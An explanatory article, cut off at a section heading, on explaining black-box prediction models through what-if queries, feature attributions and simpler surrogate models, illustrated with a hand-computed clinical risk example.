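# Interactive explanation of black-box models by what-if queries and simulatable surrogates

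## Black-box models, queries and explanations

Interactive explanation means learning how a predictive model behaves by varying its inputs. A person changes an input, reads the new prediction, and uses it to decide what to change next. A program can also run many such queries and use the predictions to build a simpler model that a person can work through on paper. Both methods are for people who have to rely on a model whose calculations they cannot see or follow, such as a doctor using a risk score or a regulator reviewing one. The widely used alternative is a fixed list of numbers showing how much each input contributed to a prediction.

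The models discussed here come from supervised learning. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers in a formula (its parameters) until the formula's predictions come close to the known outcomes of past cases, for example whether patients of various ages and blood pressures survived. The result is a function f that takes the inputs for a new case, also called features, and returns a prediction. Nothing in this procedure ensures that a human can follow the formula, and the usual measure of success, accuracy on cases held back from training, does not depend on it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for explanations to the gap between that measure and what people want from a model in use. In one of its examples, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals had treated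 those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that produced the pattern.

### Hidden models, unreadable models and query access

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret (Rudin 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). Neural networks are the standard example of the first kind. They pass inputs through layers of weighted sums, and a single weight means little by itself. Rudin's example of the second kind is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors. But secrecy and complexity are independent, so a defendant could not read COMPAS even if it turned out to be a three-line rule.

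Someone who cannot inspect a model can usually still ask it for predictions. A query is one input to the model together with the prediction it returns, and someone who can make queries freely but can do nothing else has query access. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave the language model GPT-6 Astra only query access in their main experiment. The audited models predicted stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical variables. GPT-6 Astra could run short programs in which one function returned the audited model's output for any table of made-up patients, but it could not access the weights or files. Query access is less restrictive than it sounds, because one call can cover a whole table.

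Access to black-box models varies. An interface that returns only "high risk" or "low risk" gives much less information per query than one that returns a probability, and some explanation methods need the model's derivatives, which a plain prediction interface does not supply. Queries provide information about the model, not about patients. If lowering the blood pressure in a record lowers the predicted risk, that does not show that a blood pressure drug would help, because the associations the model learned may not be causal.

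Rudin advises training readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes, because complicated models are often no more accurate on tabular data with meaningful inputs. Liu and Yang's results support this. Their logistic regression, the simplest of four kinds of model, ranked patients by risk of death or dependency as well as their neural network did, with a C statistic of 0.794 against 0.791 (0.5 is guessing, 1 a perfect ranking). This is a strong argument for anyone building a model, but a hospital that has bought a closed product, or a defendant scored by one, cannot choose the model and can at best query it.

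### Surrogates, fidelity and simulatability

The answers to many queries can serve as training data for a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the black box's predictions instead of the true outcomes. A good surrogate therefore reproduces the black box's errors. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), noted that networks are hard to understand but efficient to query, and treated extracting rules from them as a learning problem. Their algorithm TREPAN, from *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), queries a network to grow a decision tree, a flow chart of tests on the inputs.

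Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's predictions match those of the black box on a stated set of inputs. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) reports that TREPAN's fidelity was measured as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agreed. For numerical outputs, Liu and Yang use R², roughly the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces. Fidelity can depend on which inputs are used. A surrogate that does well on ordinary patients may do badly on the rare combinations that worry someone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate built to answer a chosen distribution of queries.

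When inputs are correlated, high fidelity on recorded cases also cannot show which of them a model uses. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to its predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that does not use it. Queries that change one input and hold the others fixed can show whether the model uses that input.

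Surrogates also differ in whether a person can use them. Lipton calls this property *simulatability*. In the strict sense, a model has it if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton did not think any type of model was inherently simulatable, since a deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of terms may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. People who apply the idea today therefore limit model size. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees. However, limiting size tends to reduce fidelity. The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Liu and Yang reached a mean R² of 0.976, but they had a median of 128 terms, too many for a person to work through mentally.

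Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned simulatability into experiments with people. In *forward simulation*, a participant gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different, desired one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the second task by showing participants an edited input and asking them to predict the model's new output, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" in Hase and Bansal's sense. Simulatability has thus come to mean how well a user, given an explanation, can predict the model's output. In this sense,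 a black box can also be simulatable if the explanation is good enough.

### Feature attributions

Most of the explanations that researchers have tested in this way are simpler than surrogates of a whole model. A feature attribution, for example, gives each input a number meant to measure how much that input contributed to one prediction. Its ordinary form is static, meaning that the user sees it once and cannot question or change it.

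Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, point out that someone who asks why a model gave an answer always has some alternative in mind, which a static explanation has to guess in advance. If an image classifier answers "indigo bunting", pointing to the colour blue helps a person who expected a chickadee, but a person who wondered why the answer was not a pair of denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and the beak. An interactive explanation lets users ask follow-up questions until they have what they need. The distinction is not sharp, since a static attribution becomes partly interactive when the user can rerun it for a second patient.

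Three methods recur in the literature, and they arrive at their numbers differently.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which computes attributions using a small surrogate model. To explain one case, LIME makes many altered copies of it by switching off random parts (words in a text, patches in an image), queries the black-box model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted answers and uses the coefficients as the attributions. The surrogate is meant to match the black-box model well near this one case, a property called local fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an input feature can matter locally without mattering globally, or the reverse.

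Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. Here the players are the model's inputs. The explainer starts with every input absent, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made this method popular under the name SHAP. A model cannot run with an input missing, so the explainer has to fill in the absent ones. SHAP's definition uses the average prediction over cases that share the values of the inputs added so far. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this "conditional" version as standard. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) favours Baseline Shapley,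 which replaces the absent inputs with their values in one fixed reference case.

The choice of version changes the results. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs. The conditional version still gave those seven non-zero attributions because they were correlated with inputs the model did use, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. This difference is decisive for someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden input, but the term "Shapley value" alone does not identify the version used.

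Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), also starts from a baseline case but changes all inputs together, moving in a straight line from the baseline to the case of interest. At each point on the line, the explainer takes the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each input. An input's attribution is its average gradient along the line times the change in that input from the baseline to the case. The explainer therefore needs derivatives as well as predictions. The results can differ sharply from Shapley values. If the model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over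 the other is somewhat subjective. They argued that their method was the only one of its class to meet certain requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) bases the argument for uniqueness on new axioms.

Shapley values and integrated gradients share a property called completeness, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define for any baseline distribution. With a single baseline case x′ it reads

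$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

where φ<sub>j</sub> is the attribution of input j. In words, the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the baseline's, with nothing left over. LIME does not guarantee this. For integrated gradients the proof requires f to be continuous.

### A risk model small enough to compute by hand

Take a model that predicts the risk of a bad outcome from three inputs:

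$$f = -3 + 1.0a + 0.5b + 1.5ab + 1.0\,[\text{age} \geq 70]$$

The inputs a and b are each 1 if the patient has a certain condition and 0 otherwise. The product term adds 1.5 when both conditions are present, and the last term adds 1.0 from age 70. The output is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. Effects can be added on this scale, and zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. Real clinical models can have the same form with more terms. The pneumonia model with the asthma pattern, parts of which Weld and Bansal reproduce, adds 56 components in log-odds, some for single inputs and some for pairs, and its predicted risk jumps at age 86.

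Suppose the formula is hidden and the explainer can only query the model. The patient has both conditions and is 75, so f = −3 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.0, a risk of 73%. The baseline is a 60-year-old with neither condition, for whom f = −3, a risk of about 5%. Any complete attribution has to distribute the difference of 4.0 in f among the features.

For Baseline Shapley the explainer moves from the baseline to the patient one input at a time. In the order a, b, age, setting a to 1 raises the output from −3 to −2, a gain of 1.0. Setting b to 1 then raises it to 0, a gain of 2.0, because b brings its own 0.5 and also completes the pair. Changing the age to 75 adds the last 1.0. Had b gone first, it would have gained only 0.5, and a would have collected the 1.5 for the pair. Eight queries, one for each mixture of patient and baseline values, are enough to fill in all six orders:

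| Order | Gain from a | Gain from b | Gain from age |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, age | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| a, age, b | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| age, a, b | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| b, a, age | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| b, age, a | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| age, b, a | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **1.75** | **1.25** | **1.0** |

The averages add up to 4.0, as completeness requires. Conditions a and b each receive their own effect plus half of the extra 1.5 they produce together, which gives 1.0 + 0.75 = 1.75 for a and 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 for b. If a and b can take values between 0 and 1, integrated gradients gives them the same values but assigns 0 to age. The output is discontinuous at age 70 and flat on both sides, so the gradient doesn't capture the jump and the total is only 3.0.

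## How what-if questions are put to a model and answered

Shapley values divide up the gap between one patient's prediction and a baseline, but users often want to know something else, such as what the model would predict if this patient did not have condition b. A what-if query answers this by setting one or more inputs to chosen values, holding the others fixed and reading off the new prediction. For Weld and Bansal, a model is intelligible to the extent that a user can predict how a change in an input will change the output. They consider this easier than simulating the model, since someone who can work out every prediction can also work out every difference, but not the other way round.

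### Editing one case

The simplest what-if question takes two queries. The 75-year-old with both conditions has f = 1.0, a risk of 73%. Setting b to 0 gives f = −3 + 1.0 + 1.0 = −1.0, a risk of 27%, so removing b lowers the log-odds by 2.0. Someone with only the Shapley values might subtract b's 1.25 instead and get −0.25, a risk of 44%. This is wrong because the 1.25 includes only half of the extra 1.5 that the two conditions produce together, and removing b removes all of it.

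The effects of separate edits don't add up. Removing *a* alone takes off 2.5 and removing *b* alone takes off 2.0, but removing both takes off 3.0, not 4.5, because the joint term can disappear only once. Anyone interested in both changes has to ask about them together. For age, the size of the edit matters less than where it ends. Lowering it from 75 to 70 changes nothing, while lowering it to 69 takes off 1.0 and leaves a risk of 50%. Age's Shapley value of 1.0 matches the size of this drop but doesn't show the age at which it occurs.

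### Sweeping one input

To find the step, the explainer can repeat the edit at many ages. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) uses the term individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for the prediction for one case as one input varies over its range. For the 75-year-old, the curve for age is 0.0 up to 69 and 1.0 from 70. Queries at 60, 70 and 80 show that the step comes after 60 and no later than 70. If the user can choose each query after seeing the last answer, three more (at 65, 68 and 69) are enough to locate the step, assuming whole years and a single step. A fixed grid would have to include all nine ages between 60 and 70.

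Analysts often average such curves over many cases, which gives a partial dependence curve. *iPDP* (2023) describes the computation. For each value on the grid, the explainer writes that value into every recorded case, leaves the other inputs as they were, queries the model on all the altered cases and averages the answers:

$$\hat f_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_S, x_{C,i})$$

Here x<sub>S</sub> stands for the inputs the explainer sets and x<sub>C,i</sub> for the remaining inputs of recorded case i. A curve with 50 grid values and 1,000 cases needs 50,000 predictions.

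Suppose the records hold four patients, the first of whom is the 75-year-old. The table gives the model's log-odds for each with b set to 0 and then to 1.

| Patient | a | b as recorded | Age | f with b = 0 | f with b = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 75 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 62 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 72 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 60 | −3.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
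| **Average** | | | | **−2.0** | **−0.75** | **1.25** |

None of the four patients has the average difference of 1.25. The average equals b's Shapley value only because half of this group has condition a. If a fifth of the patients had it, the average would be 0.8.

An average can also hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which one input raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it for the rest. The partial dependence curve was close to flat, while the individual curves sloped up or down. They found a similar pattern in a model of 156 patients from a depression trial, who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, switching the treatment made no difference to the predicted depression score. For individual patients, it changed the prediction by −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range. The model generally predicted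 that married patients would do better on therapy and unmarried patients on the drug.

Curves may also fan out because of noise or overfitting, warns *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), which plots one patient's curve against the average. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues suggest simulating 19 data sets in which the swept input does not interact with the others, fitting a model to each, and hiding the real plot among the 19 resulting ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the differences between its curves are unlikely to be due to chance alone. In the depression trial, the real plot was easy to pick out. *VINE* (2019) points out that a plot with one curve per case soon becomes too crowded to read.

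### Leaving inputs open

The averaging formula also works when the explainer fixes several inputs at once. If a user knows that a patient has both conditions but doesn't know the age, the explainer can set a and b to 1 and average over the four recorded ages. Two of them are 70 or over, so the answer is 0.5 in log-odds, or 62%. But the model itself returns either 0.0 or 1.0 for such a patient, depending on the age, and never 0.5.

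A what-if query can also be answered with the condition under which an outcome holds, instead of an average. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) does this for decision trees. In one example, a tree classifies the water in a cup as liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth added by a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10 °C, REASONX returns the condition that the heater must add between 10 and 110 degrees for the water to be liquid. To compute this, it writes every path through the tree as a set of linear inequalities, adds the user's conditions as further inequalities, and uses a solver to find the combinations that can hold together. The answer is also a set of inequalities, so the user can add another condition and query again.

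The same method applies to the risk model once there is a decision to explain. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is 60% or more. Only patients who have both conditions and are at least 70 reach that level, so for a patient with both conditions and no stated age, the answer is "flagged from age 70". This is more informative than an average of 62%, which would wrongly suggest that all such patients are flagged. The method needs a decision tree. For any other kind of black box, someone must first fit a surrogate tree, and the answers then describe that tree. State and colleagues openly acknowledge that they assume its fidelity is high.

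### Searching for the smallest change

A user can also turn the question round and ask what would have to be different for the flag to disappear. Now the user chooses the prediction and the explainer looks for an input that produces it, staying as close as possible to the original case. The result is a counterfactual explanation. State and colleagues reproduce the best-known formulation, by Wachter and colleagues:

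$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where x is the original case, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired prediction and d a measure of distance. The squared term penalises an altered case that misses the desired prediction, and λ sets how heavily. The distance term keeps the change small.

For the 75-year-old, any of three single changes clears the flag: removing a, removing b, or lowering the age below 70. Which change is smallest depends on d. If d counts the inputs that change, the three are tied. If d adds 1 for a condition and 1 for every ten years of age, the six years down to 69 add only 0.6, so the age change is smallest, but the patient cannot get younger. Many systems therefore let users exclude inputs, or return several different answers. With three inputs a program can try everything, but 25 yes-or-no inputs have more than 33 million combinations,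 so the search takes a lot of computation on realistic models.

### From a user's question to queries

The most direct interface lets users edit the model's inputs. Google's What-If Tool does this for single records. *Augmenting Decision Making via Interactive What-If Analysis* (Gathani, Hulsebos and colleagues, 2021) presents SystemD, a tool for business users that can also apply an edit to a whole data set. In one example, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicts which sales prospects will become customers. The user raises the number of marketing emails opened by 40% for every prospect, and SystemD reruns the model on the altered data. The predicted closing rate rises from 41.89% to 43.24%. SystemD can also search for the input values that give the best predicted result. When the user limits the rise in opened emails to between 40% and 80%, it finds values with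 a predicted closing rate of 90.54%.

Forms and sliders work only if users know which operation they need. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that lets users type a question instead. A language model translates the question into a small programming language with operations such as *filter*, *change*, *predict* and *cfe* (for counterfactual explanations). In one example, the user asks what the model predicts for patients older than 30 and what would happen if their body mass index rose by 10. TalkToModel selects those patients, queries the model, adds 10 to their body mass index and queries it again. The share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the next question refers only to "these people", another operation looks up the last filter in the conversation.

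The translator has to learn the column names of each new data set, so TalkToModel inserts them into prepared sentences to produce between 20,000 and 40,000 training examples. During translation, it gives zero probability to any word that would break the grammar. Every translation can therefore run, but it may still be wrong. Slack and colleagues tested language models that were small by today's standards. The best produced exactly the correct program for 64% to 77% of test sentences, depending on the data set, but for only 24% to 51% of sentences that needed a combination of operations missing from the training examples. After a mistranslation, the user gets a correct answer to a question they didn't ask. TalkToModel reduces this risk by repeating in its reply the group and the change that the numbers apply to.

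Text is harder to edit than a table because it has no columns. Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INTERROLANG*, adapted TalkToModel to text classifiers, such as one that detects hate speech. To answer a what-if question, InterroLang has to write the altered text itself. One of its operations rewrites a sentence to flip the label, and another looks for an edit that makes the classifier err. InterroLang first identifies the operation the user wants and then the details, such as the number of the example. If a detail is missing or several operations seem likely, it asks a clarifying question. This worked for 79% to 84% of the questions typed by participants in a user study. The operation that gives free-text reasons is not a query in the sense used here. A separate language model receives the text and the predicted label and writes a plausible justification, which is not evidence of how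 the classifier works.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes Glass-Box, a voice assistant that lets users steer the search for counterfactuals by talking to it. Glass-Box explains a decision tree that classifies loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. When the user asks "Why?", it gives the shortest change that would alter the decision. "Why despite?" rules out changes to the inputs that the user names, and "Why given?" requires them. For the flagged 75-year-old, such a system would answer "Why despite age?" with the removal of a or b, and "Why given age?" with an age below 70. If the user repeats the question, Glass-Box gives longer and longer lists of changes until there are none left. "What if?" works as in the earlier examples, and the user can apply it to the counterfactual that Glass-Box has just offered.

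To find these answers, Glass-Box compares the tree's leaves, the end points that carry a decision, and looks for those with the opposite decision that require the fewest changes to the applicant's data. Searching only neighbouring leaves would miss some, since a leaf on a distant branch may also be just one change away. The explanations come from the same tree that makes the predictions, so there is no surrogate that could be wrong. But the method requires access to the model's internals, not just its answers to queries.

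A language model that writes its own query code, as GPT-6 Astra did in Liu and Yang's audits, does not need a fixed menu of operations. A program can copy one patient's record 50 times with a different age in each, or set b to 0 in every row and take the mean. Each program could run for up to 60 seconds and return up to 20,000 characters, and GPT-6 Astra could read the result before writing the next one. An audit took a median of 12 calls and 16 minutes. Free-form code makes mistakes harder to notice than in TalkToModel, where each reply repeats the question in a standard form. To see exactly what each query tested, a reader has to read the code, which Liu and Yang kept for every call.

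### Cases the model never met

In the table of four patients, everyone has both conditions or neither. Half of the eight queries behind the average for b therefore describe a kind of patient who does not occur in the group, with one condition but not the other. A second model shows why this matters:

$$g = -3 + 3.0a + 1.0\,[\text{age} \geq 70]$$

f and g give the same predictions for all four recorded patients, but removing b from the 75-year-old lowers f to −1.0 and leaves g at 1.0. If the training data looked like this group, both formulas would fit the data equally well, and the choice between them would depend on the learning algorithm. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes the general point that, when inputs are correlated, predictions where there are no data depend mostly on how the particular method extrapolates.

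Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data in which two inputs were never both positive. A random forest trained on these data still predicted steadily rising outcomes in the empty region, and the researchers expected other algorithms to extrapolate differently. They suggest marking each case's actual value on its curve so that viewers can see how far a query is from the recorded data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that an evenly spaced grid can include unrealistic values even when the inputs are independent.

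Whether an unrealistic query is useful depends on its purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a formula uses b needs such a query, because it distinguishes f from g. The answer may be irrelevant to a doctor who wants to know how the model treats the patients who actually arrive.

An alternative is to average only over cases that really have the value in question. In the group of four, patients with b have an average log-odds of 0.5 and those without it −2.5, a difference of 3.0. But most of this difference comes from a, and the calculation gives the same 3.0 for g, which doesn't use b. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this mixing of effects as the main limitation of such plots. *General Pitfalls* recommends checking for dependence between inputs before choosing a method. It also suggests accumulated local effects, which add up the results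 of small changes to cases already near each value, although these plots can be unintuitive even for simple models with interactions.

An interface can also warn users when an edited profile is rare. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a tool for people without training in machine learning, with a "realism meter" that rates an edited profile from rare to common. The tool divides the recorded cases into overlapping clusters and computes the probability that the profile belongs to a given cluster. Because the formula compares the clusters only with each other, a profile far from all of them can still score as common if one cluster is much nearer than the rest.

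### Changing an input and changing the world

Even a realistic query gives only the model's prediction for a different record. Sokol and Flach warn that counterfactual explanations that users can act on may still not be causal, because they do not come from a causal model. It is easy to read them causally in a tool like SystemD, whose stated purpose is to help users plan actions. Its random forest learned from records of past prospects, and people who already intend to buy may open more emails. If so, getting everyone else to open 40% more emails might not close any more deals.

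The two can differ partly because changing one thing in the world usually changes others. Outcome-Explorer represents this with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and an equation computes each effect from its direct causes. In its housing example, highway access and distance from the city influence an area's industrialisation. Highway access and industrialisation influence the property tax, which influences house prices. If the user changes highway access, the program recomputes industrialisation and tax, then the price. If the user sets the tax to 300, the program removes the arrows leading into it, so later changes to highway access no longer affect the tax, though they can still affect the price through other paths in the graph.

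The risk model can use the same procedure. Suppose that condition a always causes b and that nothing else causes b, which fits the four patients. To find the 75-year-old's risk had they never had a, an ordinary what-if query sets a to 0, keeps b at 1 and returns −1.5, or 18%. This describes a patient with b alone, who could not exist under the assumption. A query that uses the causal graph also sets b to 0 and returns −2.0, or 12%. For a question about removing b, both methods return −1.0 because a stays at 1.

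In Outcome-Explorer the causal equations are the predictive model, while in the risk example the graph only prepares the inputs for a separate black box. The graph makes those inputs more consistent but cannot correct what the black box learned from them. The pneumonia model, for example, had no input for the more aggressive treatment that patients with asthma received, so no graph could have passed a change in treatment on to it. Weld and Bansal suggest adding an input that records whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. They expect that a retrained model would then probably show asthma itself raising the risk.

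Data alone often cannot determine the causal graph, because several graphs may fit equally well. In the housing example, the search algorithm found a link between industrialisation and distance from the city, but the user had to supply its direction from general knowledge. The three machine learning researchers who tried Hoque and Mueller's tool wanted it to warn people that a causal relation in the graph might hold for one task but not in general.

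## How a simpler surrogate is fitted to the answers

Someone who puts what-if queries to a model gets one answer at a time and has to work out the overall pattern alone. A surrogate condenses many answers into one model that the user can read. The explainer builds it in six steps:

1. Choose which inputs to query.
2. Collect the black box's predictions for them.
3. Choose a readable form, such as a sum of linear terms, a decision tree, a set of rules or boxes, or a sum of curves.
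4. Fit that form to the predictions.
5. Compare the surrogate with the black box on fresh queries that played no part in the fit.
6. Where the two disagree, query more closely or change the form, then fit again.

The fifth step can never be complete. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) treats learning from queries as a mathematical problem and distinguishes several kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one example belongs to an unknown concept. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a whole hypothesis is correct and receives a counterexample if it isn't. A prediction interface can answer only questions about single inputs, so the explainer has to sample inputs and may miss serious disagreements between the surrogate and the model.

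### A fit by hand

For patients aged 70 or over, only a and b affect the output of the risk model, so four queries cover every case. The simplest form to try is a constant plus one term for each condition. Least squares, the usual fitting rule, chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If all four cases count equally, the coefficient of a is the average output with a (0.0) minus the average without it (−1.75), which is 1.75. The same calculation gives 1.25 for b, and a constant of −2.375 makes the overall average correct:

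$$s = -2.375 + 1.75a + 1.25b$$

| a | b | Black box f | Surrogate s | f − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.375 | +0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.625 | −0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.125 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.625 | +0.375 |

Each of the surrogate's predictions is off by 0.375. The squared errors add up to 0.5625, and the squared distances of the four outputs from their mean add up to 5.1875, so R² is 1 − 0.5625/5.1875 = 0.89. The coefficients equal the Shapley values from the earlier example because both methods give equal weight to the effect of b without a (0.5) and with a (2.0). They are also misleading in the same way, since removing b from the 75-year-old lowers f by 2.0 but s by only 1.25. This error of 0.75 is twice as large as any in the table.

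The surrogate is too low for patients with both conditions or neither, and too high for patients with exactly one. This pattern shows that the surrogate is missing the product ab, since changing the coefficients alone cannot remove it. With ab added, the fit returns −2 + 1.0a + 0.5b + 1.5ab, which is exact.

However, the surrogate is exact only from age 70. It is 1.0 too high for everyone younger, which a fresh query about a 60-year-old would show. The explainer can state this limit or add a term for age. The choice of queries also matters. Of the two recorded patients over 70, one has both conditions and the other has neither, so −2 + 3a and −2 + 3b would both fit them perfectly. Only queries about made-up patients with one condition can show that both formulas are wrong.

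### Local and global surrogates

A global surrogate is meant to hold for all inputs, or at least for a large stated group, while a local one is fitted around a single case. Suppose the explainer only has to explain the result for the 75-year-old with both conditions, and queries the model on this patient and the two versions with one condition removed. The formula −3.5 + 2.5a + 2.0b reproduces all three answers, so it gives the correct effect of removing either condition. For a patient with neither, it returns −3.5 instead of −2.0, an error of 1.5. The additive surrogate in the table always has a smaller error than that, but it gets the effect of removing each condition wrong.

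Users of a local surrogate therefore need to know where it stops being valid. LIME gives more weight to nearby copies but does not draw a boundary. *Demonstrating Quest* (Geisler, Hättasch and Binnig, 2022) presents a program, Quest, that includes the boundary in the explanation. Quest starts with a small neighbourhood around the case and fits several kinds of surrogate to the classifier's labels there, including small trees and straight-line boundaries. It then widens the neighbourhood until the share of cases on which surrogate and classifier agree falls below a threshold. The user can also limit the number of conditions in the explanation. Among the surrogates that meet both limits, Quest picks the one with the largest neighbourhood. In an example where the classifier monitors a wind turbine, the explanation is that operation is safe because wind speed is between 10 and 50 and rainfall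 between 15 and 40. A second rule describes the nearby conditions under which the classifier would prohibit operation.

### Spending queries where the surrogate is wrong

A global surrogate has to approximate the model over a much larger range of inputs, so the choice of queries matters. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms base their lower splits on very few cases, because every split divides the training data. TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) avoids this by generating more cases. Before splitting a node, it draws random inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to that node, then queries the neural network on each. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases for every split.

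TREPAN also decides which node to split next by estimating how much fidelity there is to gain:

$$\text{priority}(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node with 40% reach and 90% fidelity has a priority of 0.04, so TREPAN expands it before a node with 5% reach and 50% fidelity, which has a priority of 0.025. TREPAN stops extending a branch once it is highly likely that nearly all inputs reaching that branch belong to one class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

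To keep the tree small, a split can test whether at least m of n conditions hold. If the hospital lowered its threshold for flagging patients from a 60% risk to 15%, it would flag exactly those who meet at least two of the three conditions a, b and age 70 or over. TREPAN can write this as one split, whereas a tree that tests one input at a time needs five.

On four data sets, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They also predicted the true outcomes better than ordinary trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, the network was 84.5% accurate, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and the ordinary tree 71.0%. To recognise protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree needed 10 splits and the ordinary tree 155. Craven and Shavlik used tree size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on people. Another weakness is that TREPAN draws each input's value independently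 from its own distribution, so many of its queries may describe cases that could never occur.

### Finding the missing interaction

With four cases, the pattern of errors was enough to identify the product ab. With dozens of inputs, the explainer needs a way to search for such interactions. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) does this by fitting surrogates to differences between predictions instead of to the predictions themselves. The user chooses one input, and SAILS divides its range into intervals. For each case in an interval, it compares the predictions with the input at the upper and lower ends, holding everything else fixed, and divides the difference by the interval's width to get a local effect. Without interactions, this effect would be the same for every case in the interval. SAILS therefore fits an additive model to the local effects in each interval, with one smooth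 curve for each of the other inputs. The curves show how those inputs strengthen or weaken the effect.

The same calculation works for condition a in the risk model, where the only step is from 0 to 1. The difference is 1.0 for patients without b and 2.5 for patients with b, whatever their age. The additive model 1.0 + 1.5b fits these differences. It contains the missing joint effect and shows that a does not interact with age.

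Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on simulated functions with known interactions, which it detected reliably even when inputs were correlated. It also classified the form of the interactions perfectly when inputs were independent and interacted only in pairs, but less well otherwise. They then examined how the effect of solar radiation depended on the other inputs in a model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. Strong radiation went with higher predicted use on hot days, plausibly because of cooling, and weak radiation did so on cold days, when people need both light and heat. On average, the curves accounted for 96% of the variation in the local effects. This figure was calculated on the same data used to fit the curves, and it measures how well they match differences between the model's predictions, not the predictions themselves. SAILS does not try to reproduce the whole model, so its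 main use in building a surrogate is to show which joint terms the surrogate needs. It cannot represent interactions among three inputs, although a poor fit can be a sign of them.

### Repairing a surrogate when a new answer contradicts it

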